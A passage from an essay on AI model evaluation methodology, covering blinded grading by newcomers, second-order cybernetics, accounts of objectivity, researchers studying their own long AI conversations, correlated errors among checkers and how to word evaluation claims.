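5. **Add experts who are new to the model.** They need the same professional skills as the heavy users, but no history with this model. It is best to give the two groups different jobs. Heavy users operate the model, because they know how to get its best work. The newcomers grade the finished work alongside work by entry-level researchers on the same tasks, without knowing which is which.

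The last step is expensive. If ten tasks take a person a week each, the company has to pay for ten weeks of a researcher's time as well as the grading. But a developer deciding whether a model can replace its researchers presumably has both the researchers and a large budget. It may also be hard to disguise the model's work, since a reader may recognise its style.

If the heavy users still think more highly of the model than the newcomers' grades justify, they can name an ability that the tasks didn't test and demonstrate it on a new task that someone else chooses. If the demonstration works, the organiser adds similar tasks for the newcomers to grade. If it fails repeatedly, the heavy users' higher opinion probably reflects trust more than knowledge. If the newcomers think more highly of the model, the organiser can ask the heavy users which faults took them weeks to notice, and have the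 newcomers look for those faults in the same work.

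## What an evaluation can claim when the evaluator is part of it

A newcomer can grade a heavy user's transcripts without sharing that user's history, but those transcripts exist only because someone prompted the model. Some writers draw the strong conclusion that nobody can judge the model alone, because evaluators help produce whatever they evaluate. If they are right, blinding and hidden repeats can make grades more consistent but cannot make them grades of the model alone.

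### The observer in the system

The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines regulate themselves through feedback. The usual example is a thermostat, which compares the room's temperature with a set temperature and adjusts the heating. The engineer who describes the thermostat is not part of the description.

In 1967, the anthropologist Margaret Mead suggested that the American Society for Cybernetics should study itself as a system of this kind. Her questions were practical, such as whether the society had the right people and how it could communicate with colleagues in the Soviet Union (reprinted in American Society for Cybernetics, 2010). According to the society, her suggestion received little attention, but the title of her paper came to stand for a much broader idea.

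Heinz von Foerster, who had given Mead that title, developed the idea. In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (1979), he distinguished first-order cybernetics, which studies observed systems such as rockets, from second-order cybernetics, which studies the systems that do the observing. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, he argues that cyberneticians who enter their own field have to account for their own activity and can no longer think of themselves as independent observers.

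The doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) applies this to the evaluation of generative AI. A question's wording steers the answer, and a test's answer options and scoring rules affect which tendencies show up. Johnson concludes that "what is being measured is never the model alone", and that evaluators should study the interaction that produced a response.

### Testing the argument

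Applied to a long conversation, the argument has five steps:

1. A model's output depends on its input.
2. The evaluator wrote half of the conversation, and the model wrote the other half in reply to the evaluator.
3. The evaluator and the model therefore produce each output together.
4. A grade for that output is a grade for something they both made.
5. So nobody can judge the model alone.

The first four steps are sound, since a tenant's own messages can change the answer they get about the lease.

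The fifth, and last, step doesn't follow from the others. Sugar dissolves only in a liquid, and more of it dissolves in hot water than in cold, but chemists can still measure its solubility by varying the temperature and recording how much dissolves. The step would follow only if we added the premise that no property of the model can be measured by varying the evaluators.

There is a good reason to doubt that premise. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that it uses to compute a reply. Together with the settings, they determine the probability of every possible reply to every possible conversation,

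$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{conversation})$$

before anyone types a word. Evaluators influence which conversations the model receives, but they don't change these probabilities. A tendency to give in to a user who insists is therefore a property of the model, even though it only shows when somebody insists.

Johnson supports the opposite view with an analogy from quantum physics. Experiments based on Bell's theorem have ruled out the idea that entangled particles carry local values that fix measurement results in advance. Johnson suggests that a model likewise holds no finished answers before it is prompted. That seems right, but the model can still have a fixed probability of giving each answer. Johnson says the analogy is not literal, and even describes the trained weights as the model's "hidden variables".

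The thesis also gives evidence that varying the input can reveal something stable. Johnson put questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, to two sizes of PaLM, a Google model from 2022. The results from single prompts depended heavily on wording. Johnson then averaged over 6 to 12 paraphrases of each question and corrected for the model's general preference for answers such as "very important". This placed both sizes close together on a map of national values, near Spain and Luxembourg.

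However, the position also depended on the method. On the scale from traditional to secular values, the smaller model scored 0.29 with single prompts, 0.59 with paraphrases and 0.78 after the correction. The larger model's corrected score was identical to four decimal places, so the correction may have removed real differences as well as noise. These results are evidence that something stable can be recovered, but they show why an evaluator has to report the method along with the score.

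Varying the evaluators can have two different outcomes. In this invented example, three groups of people talk to models A and B about leases, and someone else checks what share of the answers is correct.

| Who held the conversations | Steady lead: A | Steady lead: B | Changing lead: A | Changing lead: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants who trust AI | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Tenants who distrust AI | 80% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
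| Housing advisers | 90% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Average | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If A leads by ten points in every group, it is reasonable to call A the more accurate model, at least for people like these, even though each group affects how well the models do. If the lead changes from group to group, which model is better depends on who will use it. In that case the strong thesis is right about the ranking, but the evaluation still shows that A gives better answers to people who trust AI than to people who don't.

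In the rating model used to measure drift, the changing lead is an interaction between model and evaluator, meaning that the size of one model's lead over the other depends on who is evaluating. An organiser can estimate this interaction only if several kinds of people talk to both models.

Long conversations make a model's behavior harder to estimate. There are so many possible sixty-turn conversations that even a large study samples only a few of the ways people might talk to a model. An evaluator can therefore estimate how a model behaves with certain kinds of people, but not in every possible conversation. Memory complicates the estimate further because the stored material is part of the model's input. If the developer retrains the model on users' feedback, the probabilities of its responses change, and the evaluator is dealing with a new model.

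Leydesdorff (2009), a critic within the same tradition, reaches a similar position. *The Biological Metaphor of a Second-Order Observer and the Sociological Discourse* argues that researchers can analytically separate the perspectives of participants and external observers, even when one person takes both roles. The range of observations from different perspectives then gives a measure of uncertainty, which researchers can turn into a testable expectation. For example, an organiser might predict that participants will grade the same answers half a point higher than outside readers do. This prediction includes the observers in the system, as von Foerster wanted, and it can still turn out to be wrong.

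### What objectivity would require

Even if a model has properties of its own, an evaluation of them may or may not be objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes several accounts of objectivity, which require very different things of an evaluator.

The most demanding account of objectivity requires a description free of any perspective, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the "view from nowhere". Nagel reasons that the things that cause our perceptions also affect each other and can exist when nobody perceives them, so their true nature need not resemble how they appear to us. We can then try to form an idea of that nature without taking anyone's point of view. For example, a room may feel hot to one person and cold to another while its temperature stays the same.

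An evaluation with no point of view would have to describe the model without mentioning any user, conversation or grading criteria. A developer could supply the model's weights as such a description, but a tenant could not tell from them whether the model's advice was good. Advice is helpful or safe for somebody, so judging whether it is either requires a point of view. According to the encyclopedia, the prospects for a view from nowhere are fairly slim even for science in general.

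On a more modest account, a result is objective if it stays the same across observers and methods. People from Durham and Mexico may disagree about whether yesterday was hot, but they will both accept that it was 21°C. Scientists had to work for this agreement, because early thermometers filled with mercury, air or water gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points, and nobody had a correct thermometer to check them against. According to the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, whom the encyclopedia cites, researchers came to favour air thermometers because these agreed best with one another. That made them reliable, but it didn't prove they showed the true temperature.

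Evaluator independence is a limited form of this kind of objectivity because it concerns only the grading of a given output. For a whole evaluation to be stable, several groups have to hold their own conversations with the model, and the organiser has to use more than one method, such as users' reports and a check of each answer against the lease. The organiser should also decide beforehand how close the results must be. If users report that 90% of the answers were correct but only 70% pass the check, the result is not stable across methods, even if the users agree with each other.

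The philosopher Helen Longino treats objectivity as something a community achieves through mutual criticism. She says the community needs recognised places for criticism, such as peer review, and shared standards to argue from. Criticism also has to change what people do, and qualified members need equal intellectual authority.

To meet these conditions, an organiser would publish the transcripts, the criteria and the log of changes, invite objections, and record which objections changed the verdict. A newcomer's objection would get the same hearing as one from a heavy user or a manager. Developers often fail at the first step because they withhold material that outsiders need to criticise the evaluation. Anthropic's redactions of METR's October assessment are an example, even if the company had commercial reasons for them.

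Freedman (2009) objects that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement about context-dependent standards. Evaluators face this danger too, since a team of enthusiasts could criticise one another's grades for months without questioning a shared belief that long answers are better. Mutual criticism therefore works best when the critics have different assumptions and a test can settle some of their disagreements.

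For most evaluations, it makes sense to require stability for factual results and mutual criticism for the choice of criteria, which may have no factual answer. The philosopher Ian Hacking, also cited in the encyclopedia, would rather ask whether researchers have controlled particular sources of error than talk about objectivity. This suits evaluators well, because it is much easier to find out whether a grader knew which model wrote an answer than whether the evaluation as a whole was objective.

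### Studying one's own conversations

Some researchers study their own long conversations with AI, so the participant, evaluator and author are the same person. *Relational Structure in Motion* (Kihara, 2026) draws on an archive from March 2025 to August 2026. Over that time, Kihara came to distinguish several recurring patterns in the AI's replies and treated each as a "response position" with its own history.

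One of them began on 3 April 2025, when a reply described an unnamed "structure" in the background. Kihara addressed it directly and, later that day, mentioned it in another conversation, where it became "Structure-san". In June, Kihara noticed a reply that didn't fit any familiar pattern, asked about its identity and linked it to the earlier name. Later replies described past events as Structure-san's own history and included claims that went beyond the records. Kihara doesn't conclude that the AI has a lasting self or consciousness.

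The records improved the analysis. For each episode, Kihara separated what the log showed directly from the interpretation, and noted what the episode could not establish. This sometimes led to weaker claims. An earlier version of the theory held that a particular side of Kihara's self had existed in the same form before these conversations. After checking older material, including a 2018 article, Kihara claimed only that earlier patterns had partly resembled it.

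Researchers can use complete, dated records to establish the order of events, correct their own memories, and show that something is possible because it happened at least once. Reflexive notes, in which researchers record their own expectations and reactions, help readers see whether an interpretation came before the evidence for it, but neither the records nor the notes can show what caused a change.

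Kihara's question about the unfamiliar reply illustrates why. The question may have only drawn attention to a distinct pattern that already existed, or it may have led the model to write as a separate character, which later replies then continued. Both explanations fit the log, and Kihara acknowledges that the case can't show which is right. That would require knowing how the conversation would have gone without the question, but the conversation took place only once.

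An organiser can sometimes test whether an evaluator's question caused a pattern in a model's replies or revealed one that was already there. They could save the conversation just before the question, then continue twenty copies with the question and twenty with a neutral message. Readers would look for the pattern in the later replies without knowing which message had come before. The question probably caused the pattern if readers found it only in the copies that included the question, and probably revealed an existing one if they found it about equally often in both sets.

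This requires the same model version and control over its memory, but the models and memory features changed over the course of Kihara's conversations. It also can't show how the conversations changed Kihara, because nobody can restore a person to an earlier state. Researchers would need many participants and random assignment to show that.

*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) also draws on evidence from outside observers. Its participant, one of the two authors, had built an elaborate set of prompts meant to turn a language model into a "second brain", and within 48 hours of finishing it was handing decisions to the model. During a screen-sharing session, an observer noticed that the participant was typing the observer's words into the model instead of answering them. Another observer, who had sent four criticisms at the participant's request, thought the reply read like a bot's.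 The participant had used the model to write it without saying so.

Neither observer knew about the study at the time, though the one from the screen-sharing session later became a co-author. Their accounts are good evidence of how the participant behaved, but much weaker evidence of why. The participant had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and had stayed up all night to finish the system. Cheng and Song say they can't rule out a hypomanic episode, a period of unusually high mood and energy, as part or all of the explanation.

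They argue against it partly because the participant had gone five years without a recurrence, and partly because a redesigned system caused no similar trouble. But the first documented use of the new system came a day after the participant grew bored with the old one. The improvement could be due to the new design or to the participant's recovery.

The paper is a useful example of grading claims by strength. Cheng and Song are most confident that telling a model to ignore some material doesn't remove it from the model's context, because this follows from how such models work and doesn't depend on the participant. One case can't show how much the material then affects the replies. They have medium confidence in their account of the behaviour and don't generalise the 48-hour timing to other people.

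Cheng and Song also admit that self-awareness did not solve the problem, since the participant described what was happening quite accurately and carried on anyway. They accept that their own analysis has the same weakness, because writing perceptively about a bias doesn't remove it. They direct readers to the observers' accounts and the prompt files instead. An evaluator who writes "I may have become too fond of this model" has given readers a useful warning, but someone else still needs to check the grades.

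### Who checks the checker

That person will also have beliefs about AI and a history with it, so one could ask for someone to check them too, and so on without end. The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar problem, the "experimenter's regress", in the 1970s dispute over gravitational waves. Physicists had to know which results were correct to tell whether a detector worked, but they needed a working detector to know which results were correct.

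Collins argued that scientists escape this circle through social factors, such as their careers and the interests of their community. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that they can settle such disputes by reasoned judgement, for example by calibrating the apparatus and eliminating possible sources of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Franklin has not shown that such judgement reflects the facts alone.

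An evaluation can be useful even if every checker is biased and needs checking in turn, provided that more checking makes a wrong verdict less likely. That depends on how often the checkers make the same mistakes. If each checker misses 30% of the serious errors in a model's answers, and they miss them independently, two checkers will both miss 9% and three will all miss about 3%.

Now suppose that 10% of the errors are of a kind that all these checkers miss, perhaps because they all believe the same false thing about leases. To miss 30% overall, each must miss about 22% of the remaining errors. If $s$ is the share that everyone misses and $u$ the share of the rest that each one misses independently, the share that gets past $k$ checkers is

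$$s + (1 - s)\,u^k$$

This comes to 14.4% with two checkers, 11.0% with three and 10.2% with four. It cannot fall below 10%, however many similar people the organiser adds, and the organiser can't detect the problem from their agreement.

A fourth checker of the same kind is therefore hardly worth adding. Someone with a different background who catches half of the errors that the others all miss would lower the share from 11.0% to about 6.0%, even if they caught nothing else. This person might be a landlord's adviser if the others all work for tenants, or someone who has never used the model if the others use it every day. A test with a known result can also catch these errors, if the result doesn't depend on the belief that the checkers share.

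In practice, the organiser can't measure $s$ directly. Planting errors gives an estimate, but only for the kinds of error the organiser thought of. The organiser can reasonably stop checking when further checks are unlikely to change the decision. They should also say which kinds of checker they never used.

### Wording the claim

A claim about a model should say which model it was, who evaluated it, how much exposure they had and which criteria they used. Here is an invented example:

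*The March version of model A, with memory switched off, gave correct answers to 82 of 100 questions about leases. The questions came from 20 tenants who had used the model daily for four weeks. Two housing advisers who had never used it checked the answers against the leases, under criteria fixed before they began.*

If the tenants themselves approved 93 of the answers, that belongs in a separate sentence. Any margin of error should reflect that the 100 questions came from only 20 people.

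Johnson reports the PaLM results with this kind of caution, naming the models and the testing period, stating that all the prompts were in English, and describing the findings as snapshots of those versions. Johnson also warns readers against using the results to rank countries.

Shorter claims often go wrong by leaving out the part that the evidence depends on:

| Tempting claim | Claim the evidence supports |
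|---|---|
| "A is better than B." | "A gave more correct answers than B to tenants who trust AI, and fewer to tenants who distrust it." |
| "The model has become more open with me." | "After three weeks, its replies to me included more personal remarks. I did not compare them with replies in a new conversation." |
| "Experts agree that the model is safe." | "Four of the developer's staff, who use the model every day, found no dangerous answers in 200 conversations that they had chosen themselves." |
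| "My question revealed a hidden side of the model." | "The model began to write in a different manner after I asked who it was." |

An evaluator can leave out a qualification once there is evidence that it makes little difference. If newcomers and people with four weeks' experience get equally accurate answers from the model, the claim no longer needs to be limited to the experienced group. But if the developer releases a new version in April, the claim still applies only to the March version until someone repeats the test.
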